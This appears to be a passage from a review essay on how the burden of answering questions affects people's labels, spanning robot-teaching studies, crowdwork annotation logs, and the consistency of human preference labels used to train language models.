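| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Making sure the information was about the right object | 3.39 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Difficulty giving accurate information | 2.39 | 1.83 | 1.61 |

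Overall workload, as measured by the NASA Task Load Index, hardly differed. This standard questionnaire covers mental demand, time pressure, frustration and three other aspects of a task. The average can stay the same while one burden replaces another, so the separate ratings are useful.

The clearest benefit of the robot's questions was that people had to guess less about what it needed to know. The burden of guessing fell by almost two points whether the robot asked during the task or afterward. In interviews, participants said they hadn't known what information would be useful. One didn't realize that the robot needed to know what a laptop was for and where it usually went until the robot asked. Another still worried after the questions ended, unsure whether the robot had overlooked something.

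People felt a much greater need to recall the situation when the questions came after the task rather than during it. One person went back to the table to look at an object before answering, and another found it hard to remember small things put down without thinking. Someone answering during the task could talk about an object while holding it. The finding about recall rests on a single item, because the three items meant to measure burden together were nearly unrelated. People also found it about as easy to give accurate information afterward as during the task, so the extra effort may not have made their answers worse.

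The evidence on interruption is weaker. Ratings were highest when the robot asked during the task, but the three rounds did not differ significantly overall, and the direct comparison between asking during and after the task was barely significant (p = 0.046). Technical delays may also have affected the ratings. One participant had already moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first, and would have preferred questions during the task if they had come without delay.

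Despite the interruptions, 11 of the 18 participants ranked being asked questions during the task as their first choice. Five preferred to answer afterward, and two preferred to decide for themselves what to teach. One person would rather stop a few times than worry later about missing information. Another preferred to answer somewhere comfortable after finishing the work, even if this meant remembering more.

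Moving the questions into the task lowered the need to recall by 1.8 points and raised interruption by 0.9 points. People weren't necessarily better off, because a point of interruption may bother them more than a point of recall. Whether they are better off presumably also depends on the task and the delay. Cooking with hot oil, for example, is harder to pause than tidying. The participants answered soon after they had finished, with the objects still where they had left them. They might have had more trouble remembering if the robot had waited until the evening.

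The best time to ask may also depend on the question. Someone can still say hours later whose cup it is, but may quickly forget why they left it by the window. One participant suggested asking immediately only about objects that have no fixed place. Robots that wait for a natural pause might interrupt less without leaving people much time to forget.

Chatbot developers have a similar choice. Asking users mid-conversation to compare two replies interrupts them, but they still know what they wanted and can see both replies. A survey at the end of the week doesn't interrupt the conversation, but the answers may reflect a general impression of the chatbot more than any particular reply. The experiment with household objects supports the idea that people notice this difference, but it can't show which method would give developers better labels.

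All the results of this experiment describe how people felt. Hu and colleagues did not report how well people tidied, and there was no correct arrangement to compare with. Most of the answers could not be checked either, because participants were pretending that the objects belonged to their own household. For example, nobody could check a participant's claim that a laboratory mug was their morning coffee mug.

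### Whether the answers were right

Stephanie Rosenthal, Anind Dey and Manuela Veloso studied the accuracy of people's answers in *How Robots' Questions Affect the Accuracy of the Human Responses* (2009). A person who wants to help a robot may still misunderstand its question or not know what the robot can see. In this and later work, the researchers tested whether people answered more accurately when the robot described its surroundings, gave its best guess, said how uncertain it was or provided information about the sensors behind the guess.

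In one study, a toy robot asked people about the shapes of the blocks they were building with. In another, a mobile robot asked for help working out where it was. Including the same combination of information in the robot's questions produced the most accurate answers in both studies. This combination also did better than one that experts on human-robot interaction had predicted would be best, so designers can't rely on their judgment alone to choose a question.

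Adding information makes a question longer, and length is one of the usual measures of burden, but these results suggest that the shortest question isn't always the best. A developer who cut the background from a comparison might save raters some reading but leave them less able to judge.

People who don't want to think may just agree with the robot's guess, which would look like an improvement whenever the guess was right. Researchers could test for this by having the robot occasionally offer a wrong guess and counting how often people correct it. They could also compare early questions with late ones, since people may agree more readily after answering many.

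Few other robot studies have measured how accurately people answer. Hu and colleagues cite one that varied the order of a robot's questions and recorded teachers' accuracy, response times and workload.

A robot often asks a question because only the person knows the answer, which is part of why it is hard to check the answers for mistakes. Researchers could check them by repeating the tidying experiment in people's own homes. They could ask residents a week beforehand who uses each object and where it belongs, then have the robot ask some of the same questions during tidying and others afterward. Comparing these answers with the earlier ones would show whether people make more mistakes when they are trying to get back to work or when they have to remember. Timing the tidying would also show how much the questions slow residents down.

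Such a study would also need to last longer than a single visit. Cakmak suggests that a robot can probably ask only one or two dozen questions in an interaction. Hu and colleagues' limit allows EgoAsk to ask up to 15 questions about a single box of five objects, and a home contains far more objects. People who enjoy a robot's questions on the first day may not enjoy them after a month, and users of at least one long-running software agent gave less voluntary feedback over time.

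## Crowdwork and annotation: experiments and work logs

Paid annotators often repeat one small task for weeks or months, and the websites they work on record every answer and when it arrived. These logs cover far more work than a laboratory session can. But annotators decide when to start, rest and quit, and those decisions can hide a decline in quality or create the appearance of one.

### Months of work on Mechanical Turk

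Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analyzed about nine million pieces of work from Mechanical Turk, all of it for Visual Genome, a large collection of labeled images. The workers lived in the United States and earned about $6 an hour. They did one or more of three tasks:

- In the description task, 2,674 people marked parts of an image and wrote a short phrase about each, over nine months.
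- In the question task, 2,179 people wrote questions about images, together with the answers, over three months.
- In the checking task, 3,913 people judged whether other workers' questions and answers fitted the image, 50 at a time, over three months.

A few people did most of the work. The busiest 1% of describers each worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days. Hata and colleagues focused on people who had finished at least 100 tasks of one kind, which took between five and seven hours. They counted a description or an answer as correct if most of the workers who checked it accepted it, and a check as correct if it matched the majority. The majority seems to be a sound standard, since it matched the researchers' own judgment on 98% of a sample of 1,000 items.

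| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking them | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three tasks. Checkers also spent about 25% less time per item, down from 4.5 seconds to 3.4, without making more mistakes.

The writing became more repetitive. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82% to 78% among describers and from 61% to 54% among question writers. About 7% of describers and 2% of question writers reused phrases that fit almost any image. These people were satisficing, but their accuracy stayed high because the phrases were true. Similarly, a rater in preference labeling who always picks the longer reply could look accurate if the longer reply is usually better.

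The figures are also of little use for detecting tiredness within a day, because Hata and colleagues placed each person's tasks on a scale from their first to their last. Someone who became careless every evening and recovered every morning would have a flat line on this scale.

### Stricter standards and who stays

Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were doing only as well as they had to. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a strict or a lenient standard for a new checking task. Each task contained 58 descriptions to check, including three with known answers. A worker's rating was the share they had got right of the last 30 descriptions with known answers. The strict standard required a rating of 96% and the lenient one 70%, and workers who fell short risked having their work rejected. Half the workers could see their rating.

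The average rating was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant differences. This suggests that people weren't aiming for the minimum, since those under the lenient standard would then have done worse. The strict standard mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 people who worked under it and could see their rating, 200 stopped once they fell below 96%. Under the lenient standard, almost everyone who could see their rating kept going even after falling below 70%.

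The known items were deliberately easy. One paired a description of a tall sailboat with a photograph of a woman in a white dress. A test like this catches people who click without looking but would miss a rater who still looks at every item but has stopped thinking hard about the difficult ones.

The researchers also found that a person's first five tasks predicted their final accuracy fairly well. The predictions were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for a guess that everyone performs at the average. They suggest that customers could check proven workers less often. But they tested the prediction only on people who had completed at least 200 tasks, which left out anyone who got worse and quit before then. The threat of rejection may also have helped keep people careful, in which case fewer checks could make their work less consistent.

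### Shortcuts over a short session

In a later experiment, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022, *Cascading Biases*) looked for shortcuts more directly by recording the time and keystrokes of 73 Mechanical Turk workers as they wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. The signs of a shortcut included spending little time, writing little, listing the correct answer first and copying from the passage.

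The researchers correlated each sign with how many questions the person had already written. On average, the correlation was −0.09 for time, −0.01 for effort and 0.02 for listing the correct answer first. The correlation for copying was −0.05. At −0.09, the largest of these, a question's place in the sequence would explain less than 1% of the variation in time.

However, the sessions were too short to show much about fatigue. Workers wrote an average of about 17 questions each, and their instructions were to stop at 32. The averages could also hide opposite changes in different workers, and practice may have offset fatigue.

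Workers who took more shortcuts tended to score lower on a test whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. A model trained on questions from the third of workers who took the most shortcuts answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on questions from randomly chosen workers. Together with the prediction from five tasks, this suggests that on small paid tasks, who does the work matters more than how long they have been doing it.

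### Agreement that fell by a third

The clearest decline comes from a much smaller project, in which three undergraduates labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to determine. All three were native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) used the time of every label to find out why the students agreed less and less.

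After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of 500 tweets. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that compares the observed agreement with what people would reach by picking labels at random. With k labels to choose from,

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale, so a developer who saw only that number would have no reason to suspect a problem.

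Some of the evidence fits fatigue. The students' runs of consecutive tweets with the same label grew longer, from an average of about 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labeling without much thought.

But the length of a run also depends on how often a rater uses each label. In the finished data set, 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. Labels in these proportions, randomly ordered, would produce runs of about 1.6 tweets, even from an attentive rater. A rater who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.9. The students may therefore have come to favor one label, which could be because they were taking a shortcut, because their standards had changed,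 or because they were accurately labeling a different mix of tweets.

Speed doesn't help decide between these explanations. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine in the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students' speed had leveled off. Tweets on which all three students agreed had taken about as long as tweets on which they didn't, so a company using speed to find careless work would have checked the wrong labels.

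The university calendar is another possible explanation. The students labeled the fifth batch in a week when they had assignments due and tests to take, and the seventh took a month at the end of the semester. This explanation partly overlaps with fatigue, because the students may have been tired from studying, but a shorter labeling session would not have fixed that tiredness.

As the semester went on, the students also worked further apart in time. The table groups the tweets by the time between the first and last students' labels.

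| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues consider this the best predictor of agreement. They suggest that people who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy and ideas about borderline cases. That doesn't easily explain the first two rows of the table, because people's energy and standards don't usually change much within an hour.

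Another possibility is that the students sometimes sat together and talked about the tweets. They had no access to each other's labels, but all three reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may well have been in the same room, though we can't tell from the timing whether they conferred. If they did, agreement in the early batches was artificially high, and part of the decline came from the students starting to work alone. Kappa for the other three-quarters of the tweets averages about 0.68, not far above the 0.64 of the fifth batch.

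Tweets labeled close together also probably came mostly from the early batches, when the students were fresh. The researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing tweets within one batch, where the students had done about the same amount of work. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that agreement can fall badly during a project, but its evidence that fatigue was the reason is fairly weak. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that agreement also declined over successive batches in an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets, but nobody investigated why.

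### The same questions in a different layout

The way a developer arranges questions can change the labels people give within a single short session. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, to one of five layouts. Each person judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, and all five groups covered the same 3,000 tweets.

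| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

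The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is also the most common, because it needs the fewest clicks. People may have satisficed by ticking one box when both applied, or they may have thought too hard about the difference between the two categories. The results are consistent with either explanation.

The last two layouts are the most informative about fatigue because people answered the second question only after going through all their tweets once. They applied each label less often in the second round than other people did in the first, by 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest boredom and fatigue as an explanation but did not test it.

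Fatigue can't fully explain these results, because people also found slightly less hate speech when that question came second on each tweet. In that setup the two questions alternated, so people were equally tired for both. A changed standard or a habit of answering no would fit the drop in hate speech labels better. Random clicking can't explain the drop, because it would push the rate up from about 33% toward 50%. It remains a possible explanation for the change in offensive language labels, because their rate moved closer to 50%.

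Layout had even larger effects in a 2022 experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues cite. People labeled 47% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39% when it came second. Putting the questions on separate screens reduced the share of tweets labeled offensive, but increased it in the later experiment. Developers can therefore expect layout to affect labels, but can't predict in which direction.

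The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a separate language model on each layout's labels and tested every model on labels from all the layouts combined. The models for offensive language scored between 77.2% and 80.2% on a measure that gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets, and the model trained on single-screen labels scored lowest. Its score doesn't show that those labels were wrong, because most of the test labels came from people who had seen the questions separately. The researchers don't consider any of the five layouts clearly best.

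Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports a follow-up in which people became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they labeled more statements. The effect was statistically significant but small. People might have been saving effort by answering no, or they might have grown used to offensive language, so that later statements seemed milder. A break might help if they were saving effort, but if they had grown used to the language, they may need a reminder of the definitions.

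Beck also describes a labeling task that resembles a filter question. People reviewed labels that the researchers presented as the work of an AI system. They were less likely to correct a label when reporting an error meant supplying the right value, as follow-up avoidance predicts. This result makes the evidence from telephone surveys more relevant to preference labeling, where raters often have to explain or rewrite what they reject. The extra step may also have discouraged some mistaken corrections.

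### What work logs hide

A project's average accuracy can stay the same while every worker gets worse. Suppose half the workers start at 95% accuracy and half at 85%, so the average is 90%. Over three months, everyone loses five points, and the weaker half quit because customers reject too much of their work. The remaining workers have fallen from 95% to 90%, so the project's average is still 90%. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, and it is a realistic danger, given that 200 people left the strict version of the checking task.

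Hata and colleagues avoided the simplest form of the error by comparing each person's early work with their later work. But the 100-task minimum excluded all but about a quarter of the describers and about one in 20 of the question writers and checkers. If people tend to quit when they get bored or tired, those who remain will be the ones who tire least. The people who stayed did work steadily, but those who left might not have done so if they had continued.

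As in choice experiments, practice can hide a decline caused by fatigue, and harder items late in a project can cause a decline that looks like fatigue. Hata and colleagues noticed that many workers improved over their first few tasks, so comparing later work with a worker's first day can miss a decline that came after that improvement. People also apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is, so a moderator who sees fewer extreme posts as a project goes on may start to flag milder ones.

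Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) guarded against several of these problems in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of whether the phrase "rather than" annoys readers of research papers. Two of the researchers labeled the same 1,000 uses of the phrase in two batches on different days, each in a different random order. They did not know where any use came from. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

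The repeats let the researchers measure how much each person's judgments drifted. They had analyzed the first batch before labeling the second, and one of them said they had become more alert to some uses over time. They therefore recomputed their results for each batch separately and reported which held in the first batch alone. Only two people, both authors of the study, labeled these items, but the method would work in any labeling project.

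Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) repeated items on a larger scale in *IMPACTeen*. They asked 25 people to judge how characters in short texts try to influence teenagers. Everyone labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the same 30 again without access to their earlier answers. The researchers released 749 pairs of first and second judgments but do not analyze them in their paper on the dataset.

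Those pairs could also help test whether people avoid follow-up questions. Each text came with ten questions, but someone who saw no attempt at influence could skip eight of them. If people learned to save work this way, they should have reported no attempt at influence more often the second time. But the repeated texts always came first and last, so any change would reflect both fatigue and whatever people had learned in between.

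To measure fatigue more cleanly, a study would need to control how much people work as well as what they see:

1. The researchers assign people at random to one, three or six hours of labeling and tell them the length only after they have agreed to take part.
2. Everyone finishes with the same test items, which experts have already judged and which include difficult cases.
3. Some test items repeat ones from earlier in the session, with the order of the answers changed.
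4. People work separately, and the software records their breaks.
5. Everyone receives full pay even if they stop early, and the researchers report how many in each group did.

Some people would still leave, but the researchers could calculate how much the missing scores might change the result. Suppose 80% of the six-hour group finish and score 90% on the test. If those who left would have scored anywhere between 50% and 100%, the whole group's accuracy lies between 82% and 92%. If the one-hour group all finish and score 95%, six hours of work lowered accuracy even if everyone who left would have scored 100%.

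### Why some work stays steady

The steady results mostly come from tasks with fairly clear answers, such as whether a phrase describes an image. The changes appeared when people judged sentiment, hate speech or offensive language, using a standard that could shift. Preference labeling is more like these judgment tasks. The students disagreed most often about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and choosing between two decent replies may be just as open to interpretation.

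The amount of pay doesn't explain the pattern. The steady workers on Mechanical Turk earned $6 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage, while Prolific workers earned more than it and the students received their university's standard hourly rate. How people were paid may matter more. A careless Mechanical Turk worker could lose the payment for a task and damage the approval record they needed to get other jobs. But the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of pay.

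The length of the work alone doesn't explain these results either. Some Mechanical Turk workers stayed accurate for weeks, while the second-round drop in hate speech and offensive language labels came after no more than 50 tweets. None of these studies measured accuracy by the hour within a long working day, which a company would need to know to set shift length.

The freedom to stop is perhaps the most plausible difference. Each Mechanical Turk task took about four minutes, and a tired worker could stop and come back later or not at all. Hata and colleagues contrast this with US airmen on long mandatory shifts, whose performance kept deteriorating. The three students had to finish 3,500 tweets before the end of the semester, with nobody to take over when they were busy. Freedom to rest may still not be enough, because earlier research found that people misjudge how long a break they need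 and go back to work before they have recovered.

Many of the people who label data for language models have a quota to meet or a target time for each task. They have less freedom than the Mechanical Turk workers did, so the steady results are only weak evidence about their work. A company could learn more about its own raters by letting a random half of them end their shifts early without losing pay, then comparing the two groups on the same difficult items.

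## Preference data for language models: how stable the labels are

Researchers have measured how long people take to compare chatbot replies, whether they pick the same reply when asked again, and whether they notice if someone changes their answer. They have rarely varied how much work a rater does, so most of the evidence shows how unstable preference labels are but not how much of that instability comes from the burden of being asked.

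### Twenty comparisons in random order

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) came closest to testing fatigue, although it mainly tested whether people judge chatbot replies differently when they hear them instead of reading them. Participants from Prolific went through 20 conversations in random order, each with two possible replies. They rated both replies on a slider from 1 to 100, then picked one or declared a tie.

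Ratings neither rose nor fell over the session. People who read the replies sped up at a rate that meant their twentieth comparison would take a little over half as long as their first. Broukhim and colleagues interpret this as efficiency rather than declining effort, and suggest that sessions of up to an hour are viable.

The results don't really support that. The text comparisons took 79 seconds on average, so 20 of them lasted about 26 minutes. An average rating is also a poor measure of effort. Suppose an attentive rater gives the better reply 80 and the worse one 60, while a tired rater assigns the same two scores at random. Both average 70, but the tired rater's preferences contain no information. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether raters agreed less with each other, or with themselves, later in the session. Broukhim and colleagues recorded the position of every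 comparison, so this check may still be possible.

They knew of no earlier work on how time spent working affects preference labels in particular. None of the other studies described here randomly assigned how long raters worked or whether they took a break.

Some teams take precautions against fatigue without testing them. In *SIPO* (2025), a project on image generation, raters made 200 comparisons and could take breaks whenever they liked, and each group saw the pairs in a different random order. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers compared charts and then answered a questionnaire about fatigue. A single questionnaire at the end can show who was tired, but not which of their labels fatigue affected.

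### Time and format

Lawyers took less than half as long to compare two documents as to score one against a rubric, or list of criteria, in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The 51 lawyers judged documents that a language model had written for tasks such as preparing questions for a client interview. The model was told to make each version of a document excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, a lawyer saw one version at each level and either scored all three or compared them in pairs.

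| Task | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Comparing two chatbot replies as text | 79 seconds (mean) |
| Comparing two spoken chatbot replies | 136 seconds (mean) |
| Rating two charts, then comparing them | 148 seconds (mean) |
| Comparing two legal documents | 115 seconds (median) |
| Scoring one legal document with a rubric | 284 seconds (median) |

At 79 seconds per comparison, a rater working eight hours without a pause could make about 360, so the session of 20 was only about a twentieth of a full day's work.

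The lawyers' quicker method also seemed more accurate. They preferred the version meant to be better in 67% of comparisons, while it scored higher on the rubric only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. But those versions also tended to be longer. Some of the lawyers later judged 300 pairs with the length difference reversed, and the results suggested that length accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage over chance.

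Longer answers may be better in legal work, where a good answer often covers more exceptions. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have made comparisons quickly partly because they used length as a shortcut. Switching from rubrics to comparisons may therefore save raters some effort but also lead them to read less carefully.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people stick to a preference. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. They could rate one reply much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same.

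Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice for 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (59%).

The people who changed their answer didn't necessarily reverse it, since they could also have moved to "about the same". With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, even if the comparisons were independent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The overall rate is a little lower than the 77% in the conjoint experiments, where people saw the repeated choice only moments later. Over three days, people's moods and tastes can change, as well as how much effort they make.

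Because of this inconsistency, the researchers used only strong preferences to build and test their reward model, leaving 291 pairs. This probably gave them cleaner labels, but it also removed the close comparisons that active learning is designed to select.

People may be more consistent when a question doesn't depend on what they want. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's judgments were highly stable when they saw pairs of replies again after a long delay and in the opposite order. They were mostly judging how similar the replies were. To say which reply is better, a rater also has to decide how much accuracy, tone and length matter, and that decision can change from day to day.

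Neither study compared repeats from early in a session with repeats from late in one, so fatigue could account for a lot of the total inconsistency they measured or almost none of it.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect a preference at all. They looked for contradictions in two data sets in which people scored replies or requests instead of choosing between replies. In PRISM, 1,500 people held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. The other data set comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help with each of 150 requests. Each person first answered 60 questions about themselves, took a two-minute break, and then saw the requests in a different random order. The typical participant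 took 65 minutes.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Not all of these differences are contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same reply as well as the same prompt. In the rest, the replies differed and may have deserved different scores. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. It was 55% in a robustness check that applied the same similarity threshold to PRISM and covered 43,933 pairs.

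For a closer look, the researchers took the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion but gives a score anyway | 25 | A polite greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot, depending on what stands out | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
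| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real opinion that isn't fully settled | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from Philip Converse, a political scientist who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

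The classification depends on the researchers' judgment of each exchange. They classified all 18 contradictions about greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them. But a tired rater might score a greeting carelessly, and someone who had just read an excellent reply might mark it down by comparison. The researchers also looked only at contradictions, so we can't infer from the 25 non-attitudes how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

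PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other version. But many people may have seen a real difference between these two versions, since on average they rated the first 15 points more harmful.

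### Whether inconsistency pushes ratings one way

Using a different measure of inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues report that unstable ratings in PluriHarms didn't just add random errors. They calculated the measure in three steps:

1. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm.
2. For each rater, the researchers calculated how much the scores varied within a theme, provided the rater had scored at least five requests on it.
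3. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random set of the same rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across a random mix of requests, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent. The correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65, so less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings.

The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because that average already includes both halves. Ghafouri and colleagues instead describe the full 13-point gap as the shift from removing inconsistent raters.

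Li and colleagues also report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and checked whether most gave a score above 50. The label changed for 17 of the 150 requests when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The published figure seems to combine these two comparisons, since 28 of 150 is just under 19%. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone flipped about 11% of the labels. That is still a lot, though they deliberately chose many borderline requests, for which a small shift can change the majority.

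If the stricter ratings are closer to the truth, the less consistent raters made errors in one direction, which wouldn't average out. But this doesn't show that fatigue caused the errors. The study didn't assign raters different workloads, and the ratio covers the whole session, so the analysis doesn't show whether anyone became more permissive or less consistent toward the end.

The less consistent raters may not have been making errors. A strict rater might score every request about self-harm at least 95, while another rater distinguishes mild requests from serious ones and gives scores from 20 to 100. The second rater would count as less consistent and give lower harm scores on average, but may have read more carefully. Since Li and colleagues wrote the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, a careful rater's scores should vary somewhat within a theme.

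The stricter raters may simply hold different views. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated and more liberal people gave lower ones. But rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that they barely predicted inconsistency. The inconsistent raters therefore probably did not all come from one social group, but people of the same age, education and politics can still disagree about how cautious an AI should be.

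Ghafouri and colleagues also reject inattention as the main explanation, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. But attention checks are usually easy enough for a tired rater to pass.

A better test would be to have everyone rate the same requests again a week later. If the permissive raters repeated their scores as reliably as the strict ones, they probably hold a different but stable view, and removing them would remove that view from the data. If their scores changed more, the case for giving them less weight would be stronger. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

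### Swapped choices that raters don't notice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a computer misreports their choice. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After each of ten choices, they saw a reply presented as the one they had picked and were asked to explain why they had picked it. In four of those ten cases, it was secretly the reply they had rejected.

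The participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person chose a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. They first demonstrated it with photographs of faces, where people noticed 13% of swaps.

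The low figure probably understates how many people noticed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote in their explanation that the wrong reply was on the page. Some people described the reply they had originally chosen without mentioning the swap. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterward. Others may have assumed the swap was a software error and carried on.

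The missed swaps don't show that the original choices were arbitrary, either. A person can choose for good reasons and, a few seconds later, forget which reply they picked. Many of the pairs may also have been close calls, since participants agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Ordinary labeling software records the click, so forgetting it afterward does no direct harm.

The result is a bigger problem for developers who check quality by asking raters to explain their choices. People's explanations for swapped replies were about as long as those for replies they had actually chosen, and took about as much time to write. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the rater has a stable preference.

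The experiment was too short to show much about fatigue, and Wu doesn't compare early swaps with late ones. Researchers could place swaps at random in the first and last hours of a shift to see whether people noticed fewer of them when tired. They would have to exclude any labels given after a swap from training, because in earlier research that Wu cites, people misled about which face they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices.

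### What public data sets leave out

Developers could look for many of these problems in existing data if the data included enough detail. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) explain in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that a public preference data set contains, at a minimum, a prompt, two replies and a label identifying the preferred one. HH-RLHF, a widely used collection from Anthropic, has more than 160,000 training pairs in roughly this form, with one reply marked as chosen and the other as rejected. This format doesn't record which reply was on the left, so nobody can use it to check whether people habitually picked one side.

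Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because these data sets include similar prompts rated by the same person. They note that more widely used data sets lack repeated items and information about time. The table shows what adding a few fields would make possible.

| Information | What researchers could check |
|---|---|
| An anonymous code for each rater | Whether a person's answers changed or different people were answering |
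| The time of each answer and its position in the session | Whether answers became faster, noisier or more repetitive |
| Which reply came first or appeared on the left | Whether raters came to favor one position |
| Skipped pairs and unfinished sessions | Whether the missing labels might differ from the rest |
| Repeated pairs | How often raters changed their minds |

Broukhim and colleagues recorded details such as dropouts, changes to ratings and the order of the replies. People gave slightly higher ratings to whichever reply came second. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could skip tasks outside their expertise, which probably improved the answers they did give. Raters on another project might skip tasks to avoid long replies, and a data set containing only completed comparisons would not show this.

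More detailed records can also be misleading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the replies as they compared them. People who reread text were more likely to agree with other raters, while those who went back and forth between the two replies at least twice were more likely to disagree. Raters may go back and forth because the pair is difficult, not because they are careless, in which case a company that penalized this would be penalizing people for taking care over close calls.

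Without records of time and position, researchers also can't use these data sets to test whether a rater's state during a session systematically distorts preference labels. Companies may have such records, and they could publish how many minutes into a session each label was given without revealing who the rater was or when they worked.

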